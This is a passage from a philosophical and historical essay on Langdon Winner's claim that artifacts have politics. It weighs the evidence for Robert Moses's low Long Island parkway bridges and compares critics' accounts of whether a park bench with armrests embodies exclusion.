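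Ayres's more careful prediction has held up better. In 1976 Britain gave its atomic energy police powers to carry arms and to pursue suspected thieves of nuclear material beyond the sites they guarded. Staff vetting and armed escorts have become routine. These are real changes in authority, but they mostly affect people who work with plutonium or live near its route. His gloomiest forecast, of house-to-house searches and martial law, remains untested because it depended on a theft large enough to make a bomb, and no such theft from a civilian plant has become public. France's forty years without a publicly known theft of this kind do not show how its government would respond to one.

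### Factories without the usual bosses

In 1980 Winner noted that people often cited Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence against Chandler, but he left the dispute open. Yugoslav firms had elected workers' councils from 1950 until the system broke up at the end of the 1980s. These firms made steel, ships and cars, so such plants could run without the usual form of ownership. But managers and engineers tended to dominate the councils because they understood the accounts and the machinery. The Mondragon co-operatives in Spain also have managers, appointed by a board that the worker-owners elect.

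Swedish evidence on whether a car factory requires an assembly line depends on which plants are compared. From 1989, small teams at Volvo's Uddevalla plant built whole cars without a conventional assembly line, although Volvo's executives still controlled the company. Volvo closed the plant in 1993, when sales slumped. Its defenders argued that it had caught up with Volvo's ordinary factory in Gothenburg. Critics compared it with a California plant run jointly by Toyota and General Motors, which needed fewer hours of labour per car. If matching Gothenburg is enough, a car factory does not require an assembly line with its close supervision, but it may if it has to match the California plant.

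These plants support Marx's division of the factory owner's control into two functions. Someone has to coordinate a complicated factory, and that person tends to gain influence however the firm is governed. But factories have kept running under very different rules about who appoints the coordinator and who can dismiss him.

### Solar farms

Winner reported a claim about compatibility from 1970s advocates of solar energy, who argued that solar equipment is more sensible to build in small, scattered units than in large central plants, and that communities can understand and control small units more easily. He did not fully share their confidence, and wrote that the social consequences would depend on the "specific configurations of both hardware and the social institutions". 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) takes this passage as its starting point, and Raman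 (2021), in *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, calls the observation prescient.

Companies now build solar farms of hundreds or thousands of megawatts, such as the Bhadla park in the desert of Rajasthan, with a fence around the site and a high-voltage line to distant customers. Households put similar panels on their roofs. The large farm usually produces electricity more cheaply, while the roof gives a household more control over its supply, so the choice depends on whether cost or control matters more. Solar power therefore belongs mainly under the first claim.

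Coal has an equally mixed history. 4TU.Ethics and Technology compares Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* with Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy*. Mitchell argued that coal helped bring mass democracy to Europe and North America, because miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop a whole economy and so win the vote and the right to strike. Seow studied Fushun, a coal city in northern China that Japanese colonial, Nationalist and Communist governments controlled in turn. All three relied heavily on coal, but none became a democracy of the kind Mitchell described. Coal gave workers leverage, but they also needed to be able to organise and survive a strike.

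### Why the bomb is a special case

The bomb is the strongest example of a technology that requires a particular form of authority, followed by the ship in a storm and the railway signal. In all three, a wrong or late decision can kill people before anyone can correct it. With the bomb, the possible loss is so large that almost nobody will argue for a lower standard of safety. A railway can run more slowly to give its staff more say, but no government would accept unauthorised explosions in exchange for a more open chain of command. The bomb's danger also lasts as long as the weapon does, whereas the ship's danger passes when it docks.

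Even so, the bomb requires less centralised authority than Winner's description suggests. Tight central control helps ensure that it never goes off without an order, but its owners also want it always to go off when they give one. This favours letting officers act if an enemy destroys the capital, and in the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in such emergencies. The decision also need not rest with one person, since Pakistan formally gives it to a committee of ministers and military chiefs. Every nuclear power does seem to need strict obedience below whoever decides, and checks that stop any one officer from acting alone.

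The strict chain of command that nuclear weapons require does not make a country's government authoritarian. The United States, Britain, France and India have all continued to hold elections while keeping nuclear weapons. The bomb has affected their politics in narrower ways. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The usual justification is that enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour, but the requirement to respond that quickly is a policy choice, not a property of the warhead. For decades, China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and accepted a slower response, which would have given its leaders more time to consult.

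## Were the Long Island bridges built low to keep buses out?

The example that most readers remember from Winner's essay takes up only three paragraphs and concerns Robert Moses. Moses shaped many of the parks, bridges and highways in and around New York City between the 1920s and the 1960s without holding elected office. One of his early projects was Jones Beach, a state park on the ocean side of Long Island that opened in 1929. Visitors drove there on parkways, which are landscaped roads for private cars. Winner wrote that Moses had some two hundred Long Island overpasses built low to discourage buses. By his account, this kept out poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, while white families with cars could still drive to the beach.

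Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). According to Caro, Moses vetoed a branch railway line to Jones Beach and then told one of his engineers, Sidney Shapiro, to build the parkway bridges too low for buses. According to Calvin Seminary's reading notes on the book, Caro also wrote that Moses made it hard for Black groups to get park permits for chartered buses, so they had to go to parks much farther out.

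The story contains four separate claims: that the bridges were low, that they were lower than comparable bridges, that Moses meant them to exclude poor and Black visitors, and that they did. Someone can accept any of the first three and still reject the last.

### A foot of clearance

Nobody disputes that the bridges are low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island, told Caro that he had measured one with a yardstick and found it was eleven feet high at the kerb. Caro treated this as too low for a bus, and elsewhere in the book he wrote that buses were exactly thirteen feet high. A blog post, Urban Residue's *Robert Moses and Buses at the Beach* (2014), points out that buses have for decades used the Holland Tunnel, which has a clearance of 11 feet 6 inches. Most buses could probably have passed under Koppelman's bridge.

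Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, took better measurements in 2017. He admits in the article excerpted in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* that he had always doubted the story. He measured the 20 original bridges on the stretch of the Southern State Parkway that people took to Jones Beach. For comparison, he measured bridges on three parkways in Westchester County, north of the city, including only arched bridges faced in stone or brick that were standing or under construction when Moses began the Southern State. Braverman (2017) quotes his averages in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*.

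| Parkway | Bridges measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m (10 ft 3 in) |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m (10 ft 1 in) |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m (9 ft 8 in) |
| Southern State, eastbound | 20 | 2.73 m (8 ft 11 in) |

Moses's bridges were about a foot lower than the Westchester bridges taken together. Campanella changed his mind and concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. He called the difference "a substantial deviation from precedent" in an email to Glenn Kessler, who checked the story for the *Washington Post* in 2021. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* reprints much of Kessler's article.

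The historian Peter Shulman replied that the extra foot might have made no practical difference. He estimated that buses today are about 9 feet 10 inches tall and need some room to spare, so even the Saw Mill bridges would be a tight fit, and the average Bronx River bridge would be too low. Shulman admitted that he did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s, and the argument depends on that figure. If a typical bus of 1925 was a little over nine feet tall, it could have used some of the Westchester roads but not the Southern State, whereas at ten and a half feet it could have used none of the four parkways. Average heights also don't show the height of the lowest bridge on a route, which determines whether a bus can get through.

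Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia, wrote to Kessler that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had said that their height "was due to cost". Higher bridges cost more, but that was equally true in Westchester, so cost alone does not explain why Moses built lower than his neighbours. The terrain might explain the difference. The Westchester parkways follow river valleys, where a crossing road may already run well above the parkway, while the south of Long Island is flat, so every extra foot of clearance means longer embankments on both sides. Comparing the Southern State with another early parkway on flat ground would show whether this is the reason.

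### What Moses wanted

Caro's endnotes list Shapiro as the only source for the order to keep the bridges low. Shapiro had been chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission. He gave Caro about a hundred hours of interviews on condition that Caro publish nothing from them while Shapiro was alive, and he died in 1972, two years before the book came out. He had little to gain from inventing the order, since by his own account he had carried it out. But he was describing events from more than forty years earlier, and after publication nobody could question him.

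Katzive (2024), in *New-York Historical Society Celebrates The Power Broker at 50*, describes seeing Caro's notes of his conversation with Shapiro on display. They mention both the low bridges and the practice of steering youth trips organised by the Poverty Program to beaches on Long Island's north shore. "We don't offer [Jones Beach]," Shapiro told Caro. The notes make it very unlikely that Caro made the story up, but Shapiro could have misremembered it.

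Koppelman adds little on this point because he inferred Moses's intent from the height of a bridge and did not claim that Moses or anyone else had told him. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked for an earlier source and found none. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), he concluded that one might as well assume that no such source ever existed.

Moses answered Caro in August 1974 with a furious 23-page statement, which Boeing (2021) transcribed in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* from a photocopy in the city's parks archive. Moses denied rumours about his marriage, defended the price of his yachts and insisted that he had never been in charge of mass transit. He did not mention the bridges. This omission should not be read as a confession, because he limited himself to fewer than 3,500 words against a book that he put at 600,000, and left most of its charges unanswered.

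Moses's other conduct is mixed evidence. Paul Kern and Paul Windels, two officials from Mayor La Guardia's administration, were Caro's sources for the reports that Moses obstructed bus permits and that he kept the water in some pools cold to deter Black swimmers. Their testimony does not depend on Shapiro's, and it suggests that Moses was willing to use practical obstacles to keep Black people away. Yet Campanella found that the original plan for Jacob Riis Park, a beach Moses built within the city, included places for buses to drop off passengers, and Urban Residue describes bus terminals at Orchard Beach and at Jones Beach itself. In a 1951 report to the mayor, which Joerges quotes, Moses complained that an 80-cent fare was driving low-income families away from excellent beaches to overcrowded Coney Island.

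Moses may have welcomed buses at city beaches but wanted few at Jones Beach, which he regarded as his masterpiece. This seems the likeliest reading of the evidence, but only Shapiro's memory connects that wish to the height of the bridges.

### The ban and the bridges

Joerges's more basic objection was that American parkways were closed to buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles anyway. Timothy Davis, a student of scenic roads who corresponded with him, traced the rule to the nineteenth century, when parkways were elongated parks for light carriages and park authorities kept heavy wagons out. Joerges knew of one exception from Moses's time, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, and concluded that Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Civil engineers told Joerges that the ban made higher bridges pointless, and that the cost of building them was hard to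 justify when Long Island had other roads and railways.

In 1930, the ban did make the low bridges redundant, since a bus driver who obeyed it would never reach them. Shapiro apparently explained to Caro why Moses wanted both. In an interview with Christopher Robbins of Gothamist, excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, Caro recalled Shapiro saying that Moses first had a law passed against buses on the parkways, then built the bridges low because laws can change and "it's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up." Caro was repeating this in 2016, more than forty years after Shapiro's death, but the reasoning is sound and closely matches Winner's point that an object can make a political choice last.

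Joerges's exception shows that the worry was realistic. Buses ran on the Mount Vernon parkway because bus companies and their allies won a long argument. They pointed out that the road followed the route of an old horse-drawn trolley and that many tourists needed public transport to reach George Washington's home. Winning that argument was enough because buses could physically use the road. On the Southern State, campaigners who won the right to run buses would still have needed money to rebuild the bridges, which were too low for buses to pass under.

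The bridges also changed the reasons for keeping the ban. If a parkway is meant for quiet drives through greenery, people can reasonably argue that a few buses would do no harm. Once the arches are nine feet high, the ban is a safety rule, and hardly anyone will campaign against it. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion with the media scholar David Berry and others, the historian Thomas Haigh quoted a Wikipedia entry that explains New York's ban on trucks by the low stone arches that would trap them. Joerges's engineers had instead explained the low arches by the ban. Each now justifies the other, and people can give either explanation without mentioning who was supposed to use the beach.

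Route Fifty's *New York State ‘Bridge Strikes’ Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015) reports that commercial vehicles continued to stray onto the parkways despite the rule against them, and that the state was trying out height detectors, cameras and electronic signs. A low bridge does stop a vehicle that is too tall to pass under it, at some risk to the people inside.

So the low bridges could reinforce the ban only if someone tried to evade or repeal it. If nobody with any chance of success ever tried to open the Southern State to buses, the law kept them out and Moses never needed the bridges as a backup.

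### Who could reach the beach

Caro's account of the effect assumes that many poor people could reach the parks only by bus. In a later passage quoted by Iowa City Public Library's *The power broker*, he wrote that this was true in the 1930s and that the bridges "embodied racism in concrete".

However, a bus did not have to take the parkway. Joerges pointed out that Long Island had had a railway to Manhattan since 1877 and a dense network of ordinary roads alongside and across Moses's routes. Jackson told Kessler that people could always get to Jones Beach by train and bus. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, printed a bus timetable for the journey. They had discussed with the journal's editor whether to publish it by itself as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published".

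The timetable refutes the version of the story in which no bus could reach the beach. It is not evidence of what Moses wanted, and it does not show how the journey compared with the same trip by car when the park was new. Defending the story in 2021, the New-York Historical Society made a more careful claim, quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, that people without cars faced a long journey over local roads. Two more hours on a hot bus might have been enough to stop a family with one free day a week from going. Joerges himself noted that the railway was expensive. We would learn much more from fares and journey times from Harlem or the Lower East Side in about 1930, compared with the time by car, than from another argument about Shapiro.

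Caro had some evidence about race. He and his wife Ina once stood in the main car park at Jones Beach and counted visitors as White, Black or Other. They saw almost no Black visitors, which Caro attributed to what Moses had built. But most people in a car park have come by car, and the bridges do not stop cars. If Black drivers were also staying away, or if few Black families owned cars, something other than the height of the bridges was keeping them from the beach. Joerges similarly wrote that Jones Beach stayed largely white even after many more Black New Yorkers had cars, though he admitted relying on correspondents' reports that may have been impressionistic.

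In 1930 fewer than one in twenty New Yorkers was Black, so an obstacle to buses mostly affected poorer white families. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the parkways favoured people with cars over people without them, although the ban and the missing railway branch contributed to this as well as the bridges. The evidence that the bridges in particular kept Black visitors away is poor, and refused permits would have done so more directly.

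### How the story changed

Joerges was at least as interested in how the story changed in retelling as in whether it was true. He compared it to Chinese Whispers, the game in which children pass a sentence from ear to ear and it changes along the way. His main example was an article by a former assistant of his in a German sociology journal. In that version Moses is an architect, the parkways are Autobahnen and the only roads to the beach, and Winner himself notices the low bridges, grows suspicious and investigates. Winner had written none of this. Joerges himself misquoted Caro's sentence about the order to Shapiro both times he used it, writing "a bridge" once and "the bridge" once where Caro wrote "the bridges".

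He called the story a parable, meaning a short tale that sounds like history but mainly teaches a general lesson. The details can change from one telling to the next because the lesson does not depend on them. Lecturers who use the story to show that objects embody power seldom check how high the bridges are. Other authors adapted the tale to their own theories. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, for instance, invoked Winner when he wrote that automatic door closers discriminate against people carrying packages.

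The story is still being retold. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses the bridges to illustrate how design can shut people out, and cites Woolgar and Cooper alongside Winner as evidence, although Woolgar and Cooper printed the timetable. In 2021 the US transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, spoke of an underpass too low for a bus carrying "mostly Black and Puerto Rican kids", as Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports. His remark led to Kessler's fact check. Large-scale Puerto Rican migration to New York came after the Second World War, some twenty years after Moses built the first bridges.

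Woolgar and Cooper preferred to call the story an urban legend, one that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove, which suited Woolgar's wider view that a technology's effects are always open to interpretation. They also said that Joerges was still arguing about Moses's intentions. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges protested that the story's truth had never been his main concern and that his own version could also be told differently. He had wanted to warn teachers to handle parables with care and to question Winner's general view of technical objects. He also rejected the label "urban legend" because such legends, he wrote, have no known author and never die. He argued that this story had an author and served a particular school of thought, so he expected people to cite it less as that school declined.

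His protest is only half convincing, because the abstract of his first article calls the story "counterfactual" and the text describes the bridges as "quite innocent", and both are judgments about what happened. As for his forecast, by 2021 the story had spread well beyond sociology and reached a cabinet member. Yet he was right that the story changes in a consistent direction as people retell it. Most changes make the exclusion more complete or the villain more obvious.

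### What Winner would lose

If records proved that Moses chose the height of the bridges purely to save money, Winner would lose his most vivid example of a designer deliberately building prejudice into an object. He would still have McCormick's foundry as a documented case of intention. The town-hall steps and the tomato harvester would be unaffected, because neither example requires anyone to have meant harm. Under the first claim, the bridges could still be political, as the steps are, if they made the beach harder to reach for people without cars.

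It would be worse for Winner's argument if the bridges had made no difference to anyone. An architect who tries to keep people out and fails has shown something about his character, but his building has not settled any dispute. Shapiro's testimony, however good, cannot show whether the bridges had an effect. Yet most of the controversy has been about what Moses wanted, and little of it about how long it took to get to the beach.

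Winner told Joerges in an interview that he was interested in moral issues and political choices, not in theories. That fairly describes why he wrote the essay, but it does not excuse a weak example, because a choice can be judged morally only if somebody made it and it had consequences. James Sumner, a historian in the 2015 discussion, thought that Winner's argument about nuclear power was stronger. He suspected that his classes always ended up discussing the bridges because "there are racist bridges" sounds so odd to newcomers that taking a side becomes a way of saying who they are. He added that most newcomers soon notice so many similar cases that they would stay convinced even if someone disproved this one.

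Joerges thought that Moses had become a scapegoat who let later planners forget their own part in the same car-centred culture. People who learn Winner's thesis through the Moses story also learn to look for a guilty designer, so they may overlook obstacles such as town-hall steps when the architect seems to have meant no harm.

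## Is the politics in the object or in the people around it?

Caro wrote that Moses ordered the Long Island bridges built low to keep Black visitors away from the beach, and that the bridges did keep them away. Even if all of this were true, several of Winner's critics would still deny that the bridges have politics. Their objections concern what any object can have or do, so more evidence about bridges would not answer them.

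The park bench with armrests makes these objections easier to compare. Suppose a town council replaces flat benches with these to stop homeless people sleeping on them, and records that reason in its minutes. Within a month, nobody sleeps on the benches. The motive and the effect are both clear, as they never were with Moses, but the critics still disagree.

### Pitt's search for the values

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defended the neutrality thesis by asking where in an object its values are supposed to be. He defined a value as somebody's preference for a state of affairs that moves them to act, and objects have no preferences. He then imagined a drawing of a Long Island overpass, with an arrow marking the clearance. The clearance is one number among many, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page marks one as Moses's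 prejudice and another as engineering. The finished bridge doesn't show the prejudice either, since it consists of stone and paving.

If the makers' values somehow get into the object, we also have to say whose. Pitt's university has a football stadium, which means prestige to the president and a possible professional career to some of the players. If the stadium carries all these values, along with those behind every decision about its design and construction, then everything people make carries countless values, and saying so of a bridge is no longer interesting. Pitt also suspected people of blaming machines to escape blame themselves. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, either the driver neglected the brakes or somebody made, fitted or inspected them badly.

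On this view, the wish to exclude homeless people is in the minds of the councillors, and the park contains only some steel bars.

Miller objected in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that Pitt's definition of value settles the question in advance, because if a value has to motivate somebody, an object can't contain one. He also doubted the definition, since people can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. He pointed out that arms makers use the neutrality thesis to escape blame when they say they only supply tools.

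Winner's subject was politics, in the sense of who has power over whom, while Pitt's argument is mostly about values. If a bench's armrests are 60 centimetres apart, no adult can stretch out between them. This is a physical relation between the bench and the body, and anyone can check it with a tape measure. Pitt need not deny it, but he would insist that the council excludes people and the bench is its means. Winner agreed that things don't have opinions, and he would not hold the bench responsible either.

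### Designing for a value

In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, from the same volume, van de Poel and Kroes (2014) explain how a value could belong to an object by comparing a sea dike with a knife. A knife may help keep someone healthy by cutting their bread, but its makers design it only to cut. Engineers design a dike for the safety of the people behind it, and the legal standards for dikes are also based on safety. It would be hard to explain what a dike is for without mentioning safety.

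Van de Poel and Kroes concluded that an artifact embodies a value if its designed features can serve that value in suitable circumstances, and can do so because its designers intended them to. Good intentions alone are not enough. We admire pacemakers because engineers design them to save lives, but we would have no reason to admire one so badly designed that it was likely to kill the patient. An artifact also doesn't have to serve the value every time it is used. A speed bump embodies road safety even if somebody installs it on a racetrack to make the driving harder. Van de Poel and Kroes suggested that in practice we can often identify the embodied value by looking at what happens when people use the artifact properly.

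This partly meets Pitt's demand to be shown the value. Pitt granted that he could see what a machine does by examining it. But he would also need to know what its makers wanted in order to know what it is for, and nobody concludes from this that machines have no functions. A value may belong to an object in the same indirect way.

The function of the council's bench is seating, so keeping sleepers away is a side-effect, but an intended one. Van de Poel and Kroes treated the Long Island bridges the same way. They accepted Winner's version for the sake of argument and held that the bridges embody racism. By the same reasoning, the bench embodies exclusion if the council commissioned it from a designer.

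If the council chose the bench from a catalogue, the answer is less clear. The manufacturer may have added the armrests to help older people stand up, and van de Poel and Kroes give the designer's intentions priority over the user's. Miller, who also used divided benches as an example, offered a test that does not require identifying the designer. If an artifact needs certain physical features to perform a function that involves values, and those features have no other reasonable justification, we may say that it embodies those values. Armrests have another justification, so the test doesn't settle the matter immediately, but their position can help. Armrests at the two ends would let most people push themselves up and leave the middle clear for lying down, so a council that insists on bars in the middle has more to justify.

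More seriously, the account gives no reason to call the tomato harvester or steps in front of a town hall political. It starts from designers' intentions, so it fits McCormick's foundry much better than these two cases. The harvester's inventors wanted to pick tomatoes, and even their critics accepted that they had no wish to close small farms. Van de Poel and Kroes thought that side-effects are not generally enough for an artifact to embody a value, since they may come from an odd use or an unusual setting. But they offered their conditions as sufficient and left open whether they are also necessary, so they did not declare machines like the harvester neutral.

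### What an object lets people do

Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, bases an artifact's values on its affordances, meaning what it makes easier, harder or impossible for a particular user. He argues that an artifact has a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. By this standard, an assault rifle is bad because it makes killing easy, whatever its inventor intended.

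Klenk's account covers the harvester. The machine gives growers with plenty of land the ability to undersell growers with little, and anyone who thinks small farms are worth keeping has a reason to oppose that. The verdict can also change, which it couldn't if it depended on what the inventors wanted in the 1950s. If a co-operative rented harvesters to small growers by the day, more people would have the ability and there would be less to object to. The account also covers the bench, since the armrests give the council the ability to keep sleepers away without paying a warden. Two identical benches in similar parks get the same verdict, even if one council installed the armrests to keep homeless people from sleeping there and the other to help people with bad knees stand up.

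The drawback of this view is that almost everything carries some value. A patient enough person could kill somebody with a spoon, and Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer spends years doing so. To keep spoons from counting as weapons, Klenk would ask how many people gain the ability to kill, how likely they are to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are.

Somebody then has to decide what is normal. If the council pictures the normal park user as an office worker eating a sandwich, the new bench works in normal circumstances, and the test leaves out the people who can no longer lie on it. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also found Klenk's version insufficient, and proposed that we consider whether affordances are meaningful and grade them by their force. Some grading seems necessary, because otherwise "this bench has values" would be as true and as uninformative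 as Pitt feared.

### Do objects have definite effects?

So far everyone has agreed about what the bench does. Social constructivists dispute even that.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists of technology, developed their version of the view from the history of the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men prized the high-wheeler, with its huge front wheel, for being fast and daring. Many women and older men saw it as a machine that threw its riders over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker treated the "macho" bicycle and the "unsafe" bicycle as two different artifacts, because the two groups disagreed about what counted as a fault and therefore about what counted as an improvement. They called this openness to different readings "interpretive flexibility".

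The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win. After that, most people agreed that the tyre was a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker called such a settlement "closure". According to *Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey, 2005), constructivists hold that after closure the dominant interpretation determines how people use an artifact, and that features which seem to constrain users are really social constructions.

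Steve Woolgar took this further by treating artifacts as texts that allow different readings. In a 1991 article quoted by Joerges, he complained that stories such as Winner's simply name a technology's outcome, although what a technology can do is contestable and so investigators should study it too. Rob Kling, a critic of this approach, had remarked that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with roses than with bullets. Keith Grint and Woolgar answered that even being shot involves interpretation, because somebody has to establish that there is a wound, what caused it and whether the victim is dead.

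The same can be said of the bench. Even the claim that nobody sleeps there any more depends on when the observer looked and whether they counted a man dozing upright. The manufacturer may describe the bench as a support for older people, while a campaigner may call it an attack on poor people. Woolgar would have us study how one description comes to prevail instead of choosing between them.

The politics of some benches clearly depends on the people around them. Brey describes the plain, hard bench in the hallway of a Victorian house, where servants and tradesmen waited beneath an ornate mirror and carved hat hooks. The bench reminded them of their inferior rank, but only because everyone in the house understood plain things as fit for the lower classes. A visitor who did not share this understanding would have noticed only an uncomfortable seat. The armrests in the park, by contrast, stop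 people from lying down even if they have never heard of the council's policy and have no idea what anyone means by the armrests.

Brey rejected both pure constructivism and the view that artifacts have inherent powers. He argued that even the atom bomb's strict chain of command comes directly from people's belief that the bomb is lethal. He is right, since governments act on beliefs, but they did not reach this belief by negotiation alone. The view that the bomb was harmless would have been wrong even if it had prevailed.

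### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner answered the constructivists in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). They used "opening the black box" to mean examining how people had argued over a technology's design. Winner agreed that social processes shape technologies, but he objected to the research's omissions, above all its "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". Constructivists explained why one design beat its rivals, but seldom asked how that design affected people's communities and daily lives.

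He also criticised the method of following the "relevant social groups" that help shape an artifact, because some people are affected by a technology without ever having had a say in it. In the case of the bench, the minutes record councillors, a supplier and perhaps a residents' association. A historian could reconstruct their negotiations and explain every detail of the bench's design without mentioning the people who used to sleep there.

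Winner also complained that constructivists avoided judgement. In a passage quoted by Longo and Coeckelbergh, he wrote that constructivists had opened the box only to reveal "a remarkably hollow one". Longo and Coeckelbergh take him to mean that constructivists were unwilling to evaluate technologies and did not reflect on how technologies affect the basic commitments of the age.

Constructivists could correct the omission of people without a voice. Pinch and Bijker's approach allows researchers to interview people who sleep in the park, and their account of the bicycle includes women who did not ride high-wheelers. The complaint about judgement is harder to meet. If every statement about what an artifact does is just one more reading, a man's statement that he can no longer sleep in the park is no more credible than the supplier's brochure. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of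 Technology* defended the constructivists by arguing that Winner had mistaken the kind of relativism they hold and misunderstood how action, judgement and rationality are related. A constructivist can oppose the benches, but to persuade the council to remove them, they would have to claim that the armrests really keep people from lying down, which is close to how Winner argued.

Joerges criticized both Winner's bridge story and Winner's opponents. He thought Woolgar and his followers had come to treat talking about bridges and buses as the same thing as talking about texts about bridges and buses.

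### Latour's doors and stairs

The French sociologist Bruno Latour took objects as seriously as Winner did, but thought Winner had put their power in the wrong place. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) uses the door of a Paris building to explain his view. A hinged door lets people pass through a wall and close the hole behind them with a gentle push. But visitors forget to close it, and the heat escapes. A porter could close it, but would need wages and might fall asleep. A spring costs less, but slams the door so hard that newcomers who haven't learned to pass through quickly get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston prevents this by closing the door slowly.

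At each step, people hand a job to a thing, which Latour called delegation. The thing in turn imposes some behaviour on people, which he called prescription. To measure what an object does, he suggested imagining the work that people or other objects would have to do without it. Without the armrests, the council would need to find, pay and supervise somebody to walk through the park every night and wake the sleepers.

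For Latour, an object has this power only in combination with other things and people. Armrests on a bench keep homeless people out of the park at night only if there is no dry bandstand nearby and the police move tents off the grass. If there is a bandstand, the armrests only make a sleeper move twenty metres. Latour would therefore place the exclusion in the whole arrangement rather than in the bench.

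Latour (2004) turned this argument against Winner in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, a column for an architecture magazine. His apartment building in Paris had a lift and a wide staircase for the owners of the flats, and a steep, narrow staircase to the servants' rooms on the sixth floor. The architects had meant to keep servants and employers apart, but by 2004 students had replaced the servants. Latour agreed that the back stairs discriminated against the students, but no architect had planned that. He argued that designers lose control of what they build, so it is always hard to read their intentions from the result. He dismissed the racial reading of Moses's bridges as "pure ideology", a stronger claim than the mixed evidence supports.

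Latour's main charge was that a building that merely "embodies" an earlier plan of domination does nothing of its own, and so is as neutral as people had always supposed. This applies to the Moses story as lecturers usually tell it, but much less to Winner. In 1980 Winner had made nearly the same complaint against those who hold that only the social system around a machine matters. And in his example of the tomato harvester, the inventors had as little control over their machine as the architects had over the staircase in Latour's example.

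Followers of Winner and Latour would often investigate the same things, but with different emphasis. Someone following Winner would compare the bench with other benches, and someone following Latour would also look for the bandstand. Latour's approach better explains why an object's effects change when its surroundings do, as they did when students moved into the servants' rooms. It is less useful to a council ordering a bench next week, because the council can choose the armrests but not all of the bench's surroundings.

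They also drew different political conclusions. Winner wanted people to debate technical choices as carefully as they debate laws. Latour thought that artifacts themselves "have to be represented", along with everyone who has a stake in them. *The Public Thing* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) argued that this goes beyond Winner because it puts people and things in a single community, which changes what politics is. Coeckelbergh warned that without a strict distinction between humans and things, we lose the usual foundation for believing that every human being has absolute worth. In the case of the bench, we would give up a lot for a small gain. People object to the armrests because of what they do to a person, and a council meeting could hear from homeless people without anyone representing the bench.

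### Davis's scale

A further objection is that "embodies" makes the matter all or nothing. The sociologist Jenny Davis, who presented her book *How Artifacts Afford* (2020) as an extension of Winner's work, replaced the word with six verbs that describe how strongly a design pushes people towards an action or away from it. As Longo and Coeckelbergh report, an artifact may request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and which verb applies can differ from one user to another. A low bridge, for example, allows cars but refuses buses.

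Requests and demands concern things the user may not have meant to do. A car's warning light requests that the driver fasten the seat belt, and an engine that will not start until the belt is fastened demands it. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing concern things the user already wants to do. Allowing an action leaves it open without pushing the user toward or away from it.

| Person | What they want to do | Flat bench | Bench with armrests |
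|---|---|---|---|
| Someone waiting for a friend | Sit for ten minutes | Encourages | Encourages |
| Someone with weak knees | Sit down and get up again | Discourages | Encourages |
| Someone too wide for the space between two armrests | Sit down | Encourages | Refuses |
| Someone with nowhere to sleep | Lie down | Allows | Refuses |

The comparison identifies two groups missing from the council's minutes. People with weak knees gain from the armrests, and people too wide for the seats lose. Calling the bench "exclusionary" would be correct but would hide the gain, while calling it "accessible" would hide both losses. The grades can also change. If someone lays a plank across the armrests, the bench only discourages sleep.

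Davis called her terms "analytic stopping points", which suggests points on a continuous scale rather than units of measurement. The terms also grade how strongly a design affects an action, but not how much the action matters. "Refuse" applies equally to armrests that stop a skateboarder and armrests that stop a sleeper, so someone still has to explain why stopping the sleeper is worse.

A bigger limitation is that the scale describes only what an artifact does to its users. The tomato pickers who lost their jobs never used the harvester, and neither did the small growers who could not afford one. The machine affected them mainly through what it enabled other people to do, which Klenk's account captures better. Davis's verbs suit benches, doors and bridges, where the person affected encounters the object directly.

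### Facts and words

More evidence about the bench would not settle much of this dispute. Pitt, van de Poel and Kroes, Klenk, Latour and Davis would all expect people to lie there again if the council removed the armrests and changed nothing else. They disagree about whether to say that the bench embodied exclusion, afforded it, or only served a council that wanted it, and nobody needs to settle that to choose a bench.

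Other disagreements would lead an investigator to different evidence. If the minutes went missing, van de Poel and Kroes could still try to infer the embodied value from what happens when people use the bench properly, though they admit that this method can go wrong. Klenk would not need to know what the designers wanted. Latour would want to know whether the armrests kept people out of the park or only off the benches, so someone would have to count sleepers in the bandstand and on the grass as well, which a council could do in a week. Such tests are harder with software, because its owner can keep rewriting it until there is no fixed object to test.

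Woolgar's position is the hardest to classify. He may have meant only that reports of effects need checking and that interested parties give different reports, in which case he was right and Winner could agree. But if he meant that no report is ever better supported than another, he disagreed with everyone else about the facts, and the armrests are good evidence against that claim.

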